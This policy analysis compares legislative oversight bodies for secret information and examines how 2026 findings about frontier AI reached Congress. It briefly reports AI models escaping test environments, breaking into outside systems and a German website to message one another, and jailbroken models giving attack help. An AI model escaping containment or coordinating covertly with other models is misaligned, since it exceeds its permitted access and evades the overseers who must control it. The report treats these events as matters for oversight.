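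In 2013 the committee had an allocation of 15.1 full-time posts and £1.84 million a year. By 2024–25 the Cabinet Office had cut this to nine posts and £1.425 million. Over the same period, one of the Cabinet Office units that the committee oversees grew from just over 100 staff to more than 233. The committee also struggled to fill the posts it had, partly because of inflexible working conditions. It reported that the staff shortage, together with problems over its remit and independence, had "at times left the Committee unable to perform its statutory functions". It wanted to bring in specialists on new technology but had no posts for them.

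On May 1, 2025, the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) took the dispute to the public in a statement with a section headed "Oversight crisis". Twelve days later, officials confirmed in writing that the committee could have 15 extra staff. A minister had agreed to the increase a year earlier, but officials had not acted on it before the 2024 election. The publicity probably helped, although the committee had also been pressing ministers privately since January.

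In April 2026 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the increase in budget and resources the committee wanted, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026). The increase does not settle who employs the committee's staff, and the committee wants an independent office, which would probably require a change in the law.

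The committee's remit also has a gap. A memorandum agreed with the Prime Minister in 2013 lists the organisations the committee oversees outside the three agencies, and as of March 2025 nobody had updated the list. The committee therefore does not oversee newer security teams in other departments. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is part of the science and technology department, which is not on the list.

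On February 4, 2026, the House of Commons voted to demand government papers about Lord Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington, and gave the Intelligence and Security Committee an unusual role in reviewing the sensitive ones. The committee's *Press Notice* (2026) reports that after a month of talks with the Cabinet Office about the process, the committee considered one document on March 5 and directed that a proposed deletion be made.

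It was only one deletion, but it meant that legislators who could not see the text knew that someone outside the government had seen it. Senator Warner and Representative Himes had no such outside reviewer when they received their heavily redacted complaint. The British reviewer is not fully independent, though, as long as its staff are Cabinet Office employees. In May a minister declined to say whether the new resources covered outside legal advice on the Mandelson papers, according to another answer in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026).

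There is too little public evidence to judge how well the committee keeps secrets. Criminal liability may deter its members from leaking, but the Prime Minister's power over who joins may also prevent leaks, since a government is unlikely to nominate someone it distrusts.

### Germany's Parliamentary Oversight Panel

Germany's panel, the *Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium*, oversees the federal foreign, domestic and military intelligence services. The constitution has provided for it since 2009, and the Control Panel Act of the same year sets out its powers. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, decides at the start of each term how many members the panel will have and elects them from its own ranks.

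The government therefore has no formal part in choosing its overseers. But each candidate needs the votes of a majority of the whole Bundestag, so the larger parties can keep out a party they distrust. They elected a member of the far-right Alternative for Germany in 2018 and rejected that party's candidates in 2022 and 2025. Supporters regard this as a sensible way to protect secrets, but it can leave an opposition party with many voters without a seat on the panel.

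The government must tell the panel about the services' general activities and about events of particular importance. The panel may also demand files and data, enter the services' offices, and question their employees and other officials. Employees may write to the panel directly about problems in their service.

The German government can refuse the panel's requests in order to protect a source, a third person's privacy or the core of its decision-making, and it need not hand over material that a foreign service controls. It must give reasons for refusing, and two-thirds of the panel can take the dispute to the Federal Constitutional Court. Neither the Gang of Eight nor the British committee has a comparable way to take a dispute to court.

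Until 2017 the panel's main weakness was that its members had other parliamentary work and could not spend weeks reading files. Disclosures that began in 2013 about how the foreign intelligence service worked with the US National Security Agency made the problem hard to ignore. The Bundestag responded by creating a permanent commissioner, a full-time official who investigates on the panel's instructions and can use its powers to obtain files and question people. The commissioner serves for five years, with one possible renewal, and attends the panel's meetings. Members may also get help from security-cleared employees of their party groups if the panel agrees.

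The panel meets in secret, and its members must stay silent about what they learn even after they leave. Public comment on a particular matter requires a vote of two-thirds of the members present, so a governing coalition with more than a third of the votes can usually prevent it. If the panel allows comment, a member who disagrees with its assessment may publish a dissent. The panel also reports to the Bundestag and questions the heads of the three services in public once a year.

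The best-known German complaints about leaks concern a separate body, a parliamentary inquiry into surveillance. In 2014 the head of the Chancellery threatened to seek criminal charges after secret papers given to the inquiry appeared in the press. The inquiry was temporary, held many public hearings and attracted intense coverage, so its leaks are weak evidence that a permanent panel working behind closed doors would leak too.

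### The four arrangements compared

| | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Waived special access programmes | UK committee | German panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | 18 members of Congress | Chairs and ranking members of the defence committees, 8 to 12 people | Nine members from both Houses | Members of the Bundestag; the number varies by term |
| Who chooses them | The presiding officers of each chamber | Access comes with committee rank | Prime Minister nominates, each House appoints | The Bundestag elects them |
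| Staff | About 20, hired by the committee | None mentioned in the waiver clause | Cabinet Office employees; 15.1 posts in 2013, nine in 2024–25, increase since agreed | Permanent commissioner and cleared staff |
| Records | Its own classified files, in vaults | Members receive the information and the reasons; no rule on keeping them | Written and oral evidence; a classified version of each report | Files and data on demand |
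| Publication | Public hearings and reports; the Commission decided what to declassify | No provision | Yes, once the Prime Minister has cleared the text | Regular reports; comment on a secret matter needs a two-thirds vote |
| Known leaks | Television remark in 1949; extract lost in 1953 | None publicly known | Too little evidence | Too little evidence |

The joint committee and the German panel both gave secret information to a small group of legislators, helped by experts who answered to them. In both, legislators decided which of their colleagues to admit, as the House intelligence committee proposed for covert action in 2009. Britain has a small group and a dedicated staff, but for years the staff was too small and too dependent on the Cabinet Office to supply much expertise. The law on waived programmes provides only for a small group.

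It is impossible to tell whether expert staff led to more leaks. The joint committee has the worst record of the four, but its history is also the most open. The secrets in the cases that matter are more than seventy years old, and Wellerstein could read the FBI's file on the lost extract. Nobody outside government can read such a file for a waived programme today. Two failures in thirty years are also too few to establish a rate, and only the one on the train involved the staff.

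A better test would compare a single group before and after it gained experts. Germany's panel is the closest case, because its commissioner started work in 2017 while its secrecy rules stayed much the same. But there seems to be no public count of leaks for either period, and counting newspaper stories would not separate the panel's leaks from leaks by the intelligence services or the Chancellery.

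## How findings about frontier AI reached legislators in 2026

The joint committee, the Pentagon's waiver clause, and the British and German panels all rest on rules about which legislators receive secret information. The United States has no such rule for AI findings, so what members of Congress learned about frontier AI in 2026 depended on what officials chose to publish or share and what developers chose to show them.

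### Testing under the June 2026 order

CAISI was already testing models under voluntary agreements with developers when the White House issued Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. In May the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Earlier agreements had given the government access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

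The order gave the lead to other agencies. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" within 60 days. The process uses secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, and the order does not name CAISI.

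The same agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model still in development would qualify. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

Agencies may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order never mentions Congress, but it does not forbid officials from briefing a committee, and it leaves existing reporting duties in place. The National Security Agency's larger role may help the intelligence committees, which already oversee the agency, but the administration could argue that these tests are not intelligence activities.

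The benchmarks cover hacking, so even a committee that received every result would not learn from them whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or whether a developer protects its models from theft. The Congressional Research Service also warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short.

The order relies on money Congress had already approved. The Congressional Research Service noted that this left the funding of some of the new work unclear. Using existing money also let the agencies start without asking Congress for more, a request that would have given the appropriations committees a natural occasion to ask what the tests involved.

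### Reports that CAISI had to stop publishing

A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. The article relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI keep working and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed to its public evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, one of which had revealed significant security weaknesses. He argued that publication helps outside researchers and lets businesses avoid unsafe products.

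Budd supported the National Security Agency's involvement and wanted the two bodies to work together. He read the order as letting the agency's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order's wording is ambiguous, and it may let the director decide only which models count as covered.

There are good reasons to withhold some test results. Criminals could learn from a detailed report which model is best at breaking into a hospital's network, or a developer could use it to train a model to do well on a known test. Neither reason would justify withholding everything, because CAISI could publish a general conclusion and leave out the method.

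Publication also matters because it reaches all 535 members of Congress at once. When a tester publishes a report, no agency or committee chair decides which members may read it, and members can discuss it with anyone. If the tester stops publishing, members have to ask for a briefing, and they may not know there is anything to ask about.

It is unclear whether CAISI has resumed its public reports. By November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If that office hears results first, it could influence what the testers later tell a committee.

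### The August framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On August 4, officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that only a select group of companies that might choose to take part would know the details.

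People briefed on the meetings disclosed parts of the framework to Axios. They said it covers only closed models (those not released for public download) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

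A review that starts a month before release leaves a committee little time to hear about a dangerous result and respond. It also gives the government little information about models that a company uses only internally.

The order requires a classified benchmarking process, but it does not require officials to classify or publish the framework. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the document private (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). Officials might reasonably withhold details of how they store a company's unreleased model, but publishing the definition of a covered model or the list of agencies involved seems less likely to cause harm.

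Companies outside the meeting also complained that they could not judge whether to volunteer for a review whose rules they had not seen. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the rules under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Complaint* (2026) names four defendants: the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, and the White House offices for cyber and science policy. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, the group argued that the administration had a history of using regulation to play companies off against one another. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. Protect Democracy and the administration reached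 an agreement that month, but in early November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

There is no public record of any congressional committee receiving the framework or a benchmark result, though one could have received either in secret. Even so, the companies that attended the August meeting knew more about the government's testing rules than most members of Congress did.

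### Briefings by the developers

Congress heard more from the companies. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can quickly find and exploit serious software flaws, and withheld it from full public release. Over the following months, developers, outside experts and at least one senior official gave legislators accounts of what such models could do. The table lists the sessions with the most complete public records.

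| Date in 2026 | Who briefed | Audience | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Staff of the House Homeland Security Committee | New models with advanced hacking abilities |
| By mid-May | General Joshua Rudd, director of the National Security Agency | Senators Tom Cotton and Mark Warner | Mythos |
| May | Anthropic | Members of the House Homeland Security Committee | Live demonstration of Mythos |
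| Late July (planned) | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Administration officials and members of Congress | OpenAI's next family of models |
| September 16 (planned) | Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra | Senators of both parties | Dangers of AI |

Rudd's briefing is the only one in the table given by a government official, and the only legislators known to have heard it are the two leaders of the Senate intelligence committee.

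The April sessions covered the new models and what they meant for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. They also touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House. Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff.

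A committee aide described both April briefings as classified, which is slightly odd because the government usually has no power to classify a developer's own test results. The companies may have discussed work they had done for agencies, or the staff may have wanted to raise government intelligence about China. Either way, the classification restricted what staff could repeat, even if much of what they heard was the companies' own accounts of their products.

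Members of the same committee had also attended a session on jailbroken models, whose built-in safeguards users have bypassed. The presenters showed them how such a model could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary". Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said that Congress was "light years behind". He was struck that most of it was "readily off the shelf", which means that much of what alarmed these members was not secret.

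In May, Anthropic executives gave members a live demonstration of how Mythos could find and reason through software flaws. According to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, an aide called it one of the first such demonstrations for Congress and said it had "reinforced the urgency" of giving federal agencies access to the most advanced American models.

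That conclusion may be correct, but it also suited Anthropic. The company was in a legal dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated it a supply chain risk. Members who watched the demonstration asked whether the dispute was affecting other agencies' use of its models. They also asked about safeguards, Chinese access to chips and the exposure of water systems.

Altman's meetings also combined information with lobbying. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that he met congressional leaders in the first week of June, when OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation. In July, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said Altman would return the following week to brief the administration and legislators. The meetings would partly cover the new models and how they would affect work, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal,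 *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). It is unclear whether the July briefings took place as planned, or which legislators attended.

### What legislators cannot check

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else and can brief Congress before the government has tested it, but the developer also decides what to show. A live demonstration shows that a model can find a flaw in software the company chose, but not how often the model fails, whether it would work against a well-defended network, or how easily someone could remove its safeguards. To learn these things, a legislator would need the full test results, including failed attempts, and someone who could interpret them.

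Legislators find it even harder to ask about an incident that the company has not mentioned. On September 4, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's models had broken into a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a passage saying that company officials had learned of this weeks earlier but "kept it under wraps". It is not clear whether they knew by the time of Altman's planned July briefings, but even if they did, a senator who met him that week would have had no reason to ask about the break-in.

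Developers sometimes volunteer bad news. OpenAI reported two more security breaches hours after the August 4 White House meeting, according to Semafor. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of test environments and entered outside organisations' systems. But a legislator who hears about one incident cannot tell how many others there were.

Developers may also have reasons to exaggerate. A company that wants government contracts, or tighter controls on Chinese competitors, benefits if legislators believe that its model is exceptionally powerful. The same company may want to play down how often its safeguards fail. Legislators therefore cannot correct for bias by assuming that a developer always errs in the same direction.

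McDaniel (2026) reported in September, in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most*, that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not authorised to use the more advanced systems at the centre of the debate. Hands-on use would help staff recognise implausible claims, though it would not replace a proper evaluation.

Legislators may need the briefer's own records to check a briefing, as Senator Rockefeller's aides found with the CIA's interrogation programme. Records of a model's behaviour are usually on the developer's computers, so a committee that did not trust a briefing would have to persuade the company to hand them over or subpoena them.

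Some legislators have looked for other advisers. In September Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, organised a private bipartisan briefing on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, according to Axios. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, published by The Next Web, reported that the three speakers were to have an hour. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had already left Google and was warning publicly about the technology. Outside experts like these can tell senators what to ask a company, but they have no automatic access to the government's classified tests or a developer's internal logs.

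In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. They plan to have developers, independent experts and government officials brief them, especially after security incidents (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Hearing several accounts of the same incident should make omissions easier to notice. But a caucus is informal and cannot compel anyone to attend or produce documents. Leading developers also agreed, in a September accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors, who may become another source of findings.

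### What Congress asked for

On June 12, the Commerce Department responded to an AI finding by ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an undisclosed national security concern. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

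The department and the company then negotiated in private for 18 days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the department lifted the restrictions completely on June 30. Five Democratic senators described the concern as "a narrow jailbreak finding" in an August 3 letter released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), but did not say who had made the finding.

Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly signed the letter to six senior officials. They argued that when the executive branch uses powers delegated by Congress, such as export controls, it must keep Congress "fully apprised". They asked nine questions and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

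The senators asked about the standards and legal authority for restricting a model, the agencies responsible, and how a company could contest a decision. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They did not ask for any benchmark results or for the evidence behind the June order to Anthropic, so even a complete reply would not have told them whether the department had overreacted. Their questions were still a sensible place to start, since Congress can write rules for a process without knowing the details of a particular jailbreak.

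The Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) identifies Warner as vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, a position that makes him a member of the Gang of Eight. He therefore had less need of a public letter than the other signatories. His decision to sign suggests either that private channels had not given him the answers or that he wanted the administration to give them publicly.

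Republicans, including Budd, also wanted more information or oversight. Senator Todd Young of Indiana pressed the White House for more AI oversight in September and warned that attackers could use AI against hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*).

On September 14, Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer, another of the eight, called for a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted senior officials to explain how they were testing frontier models, keeping advanced technology from China and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks. His statement gave no date for the briefing and named no officials who would attend, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026).

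Schumer's 2026 request had a precedent. In July 2023, as majority leader, he invited all 100 senators to a classified briefing on AI, which he called the first of its kind, according to *Senate to receive classified brief on AI threats and national security* (Elkind, 2023). About 70 came, and the speakers included the deputy defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. Schumer had announced that the briefing would cover how the government was using and investing in AI. His 2026 request was more awkward for the administration because it asked officials to account for how they supervised private companies.

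*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators wrote to the administration in October about industry's influence on the still-unpublished framework. The companies had reviewed the document in August, so the senators had reason to ask whether the companies had also shaped it.

It is unclear whether the administration replied to any of these letters. A reply to the five senators could have been partly classified, and officials may have answered others privately. No one appears to have reported that Schumer's briefing took place. But on August 4, the day after the five senators wrote, the administration told companies that it would not publish the framework, and three months later it refused to give Protect Democracy key documents about the framework.

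None of these senators could issue a subpoena alone. The President's party controlled both chambers, so the Democrats who signed most of the requests did not chair the committees. The Democratic chairs who take over in January 2027 will be better able to insist on an answer.

### What the law requires

No federal law appears to create a general duty to send Congress the results of frontier model tests. Several bills would make the tests themselves mandatory. Roll Call (2026) reported on the day of the June order that Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed a programme of compulsory reviews at the Energy Department.

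Three newer proposals would give a regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models: Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and a bipartisan House draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Schiff's goes furthest because developers would need the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Any of these bills would probably produce more findings than a voluntary system. But a regulator in the executive branch could still keep its findings from Congress unless the final law required it to report them.

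California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of "critical safety incidents" from January 1, 2027. Frontier AI developers must report these incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The annual summary must combine and anonymize the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

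The summary gives every state legislator the same information, and nobody needs a clearance to read it. If it showed twelve incidents one year and forty the next, legislators would have good reason to hold hearings. But they could not tell from it whether one careless developer had caused most of the forty, so they would not know which company to question. Anonymity may also protect companies imperfectly, because there are few frontier developers and a reader might match an incident to a news story.

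The law also lets the office or the state's attorney general send the legislature individual incident reports, after considering the same kinds of risk. These reports could fill some of the gaps in the summary, but the legislature has no guarantee of receiving them.

SB 53 also covers fewer events than the term "critical safety incident" might suggest. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at the German website might not qualify. An ordinary test result would not qualify either, even if it revealed a dangerous ability.

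### No public record of a Gang of Eight briefing

There is no public record of the Gang of Eight receiving a briefing on an AI finding. The closest known case is Rudd's briefing on Mythos for Cotton and Warner, who belong to both the Gang of Eight and the Gang of Four. Government Executive reported that Warner mentioned the briefing to Politico without giving details.

It is unclear whether Rudd described his agency's own tests, passed on Anthropic's results or discussed what foreign governments might do with such a model. Only the agency's test results would clearly be an AI finding. It is also unclear whether the leaders of the House intelligence committee had a similar briefing, or whether Cotton and Warner could tell their colleagues what they had heard. Altman's June meeting with congressional leaders may have included some of the eight, but he was speaking for a company.

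There is no public record of such a briefing, but the eight could have heard about a dangerous model in secret. The surveillance briefings that began in October 2001 stayed secret for four years. Schumer's call for a briefing and Warner's signature on the August letter are weak evidence that the eight had not been briefed, at least on the testing framework. But a leader who had already been briefed might make the same public request, since it would be one of the few ways to get the information to other senators without revealing it.

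## Applying the eight-leader rule to AI findings

Congress could bring AI findings under the eight-leader rule by adding a few lines to section 3093. The rule was written for covert action, so whether this would be wise depends on how well each part of it suits test results, thefts and security failures at private companies. The analysis below is original, except for facts and proposals credited to others.

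### What would set the rule off, and who would decide

The President must normally report a covert action before it begins, which sets a deadline for telling the eight leaders. An AI finding has no comparable starting point, since testers may notice a weakness one week, reproduce it the next, and spend a month arguing about how serious it is. Unless the law set a deadline, such as two days after an agency head confirms the result, an administration could tell the eight leaders months later and still comply.

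The legal test would also exclude very little, because almost any serious result about a frontier model could count as "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests". But a model's power to damage the country is a reason to tell more legislators, and has little to do with whether it is safe to tell them. A better test would be whether the details would help an attacker before anyone could fix the problem. That would cover instructions for defeating a safeguard, but usually not the mere fact that the safeguard failed.

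The President would decide whether to restrict notice, as with covert action, but his reasons for secrecy would be different. A President who restricts notice of a covert action is protecting an operation he ordered and will have to answer for. With an AI finding, he might be protecting a company his administration has promoted, or officials who raised no objection to a dangerous model's release.

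The government's testers are badly placed to resist him. By November 2026 CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its officials were also reporting informally to a White House office.

Congress could instead put the duty on the head of the agency that made the finding, as it did when it required the FBI director to report counterintelligence investigations of candidates. An agency head still answers to the President, but would have a better reason to insist on speaking because staying silent would mean personally breaking the law.

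### Which legislators would hear

The four intelligence committee leaders among the eight are a sensible audience for news that a foreign intelligence service has stolen from an AI company, but a less obvious one for news that a chatbot's safeguards do not work. Much of the legislation on AI products would go through the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The House Science Committee oversees CAISI's parent agency, and the two homeland security committees oversee the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. None of these committees has a seat among the eight. The U.S. Code lets the President add other members of "the congressional leadership", but that phrase probably does not cover the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

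Andy Ogles chairs the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity. At a hearing on June 4, 2026, he said that the agency's work under the June order would be "a central oversight question for this subcommittee", according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Under an eight-leader rule, Ogles could question the agency about how it warned power companies of a dangerous model, but he might not know what the government had found.

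Congress addressed a similar problem in 1991, when it required agencies to give the intelligence committees, on request, information about American military personnel who were missing or held prisoner. Those committees, following their own security rules, had to share it on request with any other committee or member and with cleared staff. A clause like this for AI findings would let the Commerce committees request what the intelligence committees had received.

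The number of outsiders who already know about a finding also matters. Ogles told the hearing that the developer of the most advanced model had judged it too dangerous for public release, but had shared it with roughly 50 large companies so they could find and fix flaws. Those companies may have used the model without knowing what government testers had found. Still, if hundreds of engineers know about a weakness, keeping it from a few dozen legislators does little to prevent a leak.

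### Expert help

A leader who hears about an AI finding would often need an expert to explain it, and current rules would make it hard to find one quickly. House employees cannot get interim clearances, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a committee that realised only on the day of a briefing that it needed a machine-learning specialist would have to wait for a full investigation of its candidate. Membership of Senate Commerce also does not entitle a senator to an extra cleared aide in their personal office.

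A committee could get around this by clearing its specialists before it needed them, or by borrowing some from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress and has positions that require clearances. The old atomic energy committee solved the problem by employing about 20 people of its own. Section 3093 does not require or forbid any of these arrangements, so adding AI findings to it would leave the administration free to exclude experts. That would be a serious weakness. Erwin reports that some observers think the eight leaders' influence over a covert action depends at least as much on their ability to oversee it as on their legal powers.

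### How long 180 days is in AI development

The President can keep a covert action from the full intelligence committees for 180 days, then renew the restriction. A proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives some idea of how much can happen in that time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the process by which AI models build ever better successors.

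Under this speed limit, a developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, though Amodei said it might lengthen the period.

Suppose a developer finishes such a model on day 0, government testers find something alarming, and the President tells the eight leaders on day 2. With a 60-to-90-day wait, the developer could start using the model to work on its successor sometime between day 60 and day 90. The President would not have to tell the intelligence committees until day 182, roughly three to four months later. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, the gap would be 168 days.

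Amodei was writing about the pace of development, not about informing Congress, and a new model would not necessarily appear the day after a waiting period ended. But if Congress ever gave the government power to extend the waiting period, legislators would want to know about alarming findings before it ended.

Competition also limits how long secrecy is useful. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei notes in a passage summarised in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). A danger that testers find in one company's model in January could be present in a rival's by June, while most of Congress still doesn't know about it in either model.

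Some parts of an AI finding stay sensitive for years, such as the identity of a spy who reported a theft or a working method for making a pathogen. Most of the rest quickly stops being sensitive because developers repair safeguards and replace models. Each piece of information should therefore have its own time limit. Restricting a whole finding because one paragraph is dangerous would keep far too much from legislators.

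### What eight leaders could do about a finding

A leader who objects to a covert action can ask the President to cancel it. If the finding is about a dangerous AI model, the President may have nothing to cancel, because a company built the model and is running it. He can pressure the company or use existing powers, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department applied to Anthropic's models in June 2026. Compulsory tests, security standards and rules on who pays for damage need an act of Congress.

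Section 3093 also forbids any covert action intended to influence "United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". The eight-leader rule was designed for secrets about events abroad. An AI finding, however, will often concern an American company's product that millions of Americans use, and legislators will have to consider what American law should do about it.

Two of the eight, the Speaker and the Senate majority leader, largely decide which bills reach a vote, so convincing them that the danger is real could bring a stalled bill to the floor. But they would have to persuade colleagues to vote for it without explaining why it was urgent. The leaders briefed on Russian interference in 2016 faced a similar difficulty and produced a letter that did not mention Russia.

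### When the secret belongs to a company

A covert action is the government's own secret, but a report on a frontier model may also contain trade secrets, such as how the developer trains models or detects misuse. The government can classify only information that it owns, controls, or had produced, so some of the most valuable details may not be classified.

Other laws protect companies' trade secrets. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose them unless the law authorises it, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold them from the public. But the Freedom of Information Act does not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress, which agencies generally take to mean committees, not individual members. Trade secrecy is therefore a good reason to require a secure reading room and ban copying, but a weak reason to brief only eight legislators.

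A senator could still read a company's safeguard design into the *Congressional Record*, and the Speech or Debate Clause would prevent the company from suing. Briefing fewer people makes this less likely, as does leaving the design out of the briefing. Legislators usually need to know that a safeguard failed, how badly and how often, but they seldom need the code.

### Senator Burr and market-moving information

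Several frontier AI developers now have publicly traded shares, so someone who learned of a finding early could profit by trading on it. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which also develops AI models, had raised $75 billion in June. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait and other safety measures, according to Parekh. News that the company's safeguards had failed could presumably make them fall.

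A member of the Gang of Eight has already been investigated for trading while holding sensitive information. On February 13, 2020, Senator Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, sold shares worth between $628,000 and $1.72 million. About a week later, the stock market began to fall steeply as the coronavirus spread. Burr also sat on the Senate health committee, and senators had received official briefings on the virus. He said he had relied only on public news, particularly CNBC's reporting from Asia.

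The FBI seized Burr's phone in May 2020, and he gave up the chairmanship. The Justice Department closed its investigation in January 2021 without charging him. That October, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces insider trading rules, said in a court filing that Burr had important nonpublic information about the virus when he sold his shares. The filing also described a call the same day Burr sold between him and his brother-in-law, who called a broker a minute later and sold shares too. The commission ended its investigation in January 2023 and took no action.

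No authority has therefore established that Burr broke the law, and nobody has publicly traced his decision to a restricted briefing. His case mainly shows how hard such suspicions are to resolve. He had a plausible innocent explanation because so much news about the virus was public. The Speech or Debate Clause may also prevent prosecutors from using what a senator heard in a committee briefing as evidence.

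The STOCK Act of 2012 makes clear that the ban on insider trading covers members of Congress and their staff. They owe a duty of trust to Congress, the government and the public, so a senator who learned in a secret briefing that a thief had copied a developer's best model could not lawfully use that information to sell the developer's shares. The same reasoning probably covers shares in a supplier or a competitor, if the finding would clearly affect their price.

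The act also requires members to report most trades of more than $1,000 in individual shares within 30 days of learning of the trade, and no later than 45 days after it. As passed in 2012, it did not require them to sell shares in companies they oversee or to report which briefings they had attended.

Under the eight-leader rule, that reporting would reveal little at the time. A leader who heard about an AI finding on day 2 and sold shares on day 3 would have to report the sale by day 48. The public could then see the sale, but the finding might stay secret past day 182, so nobody outside the group would have reason to connect the two.

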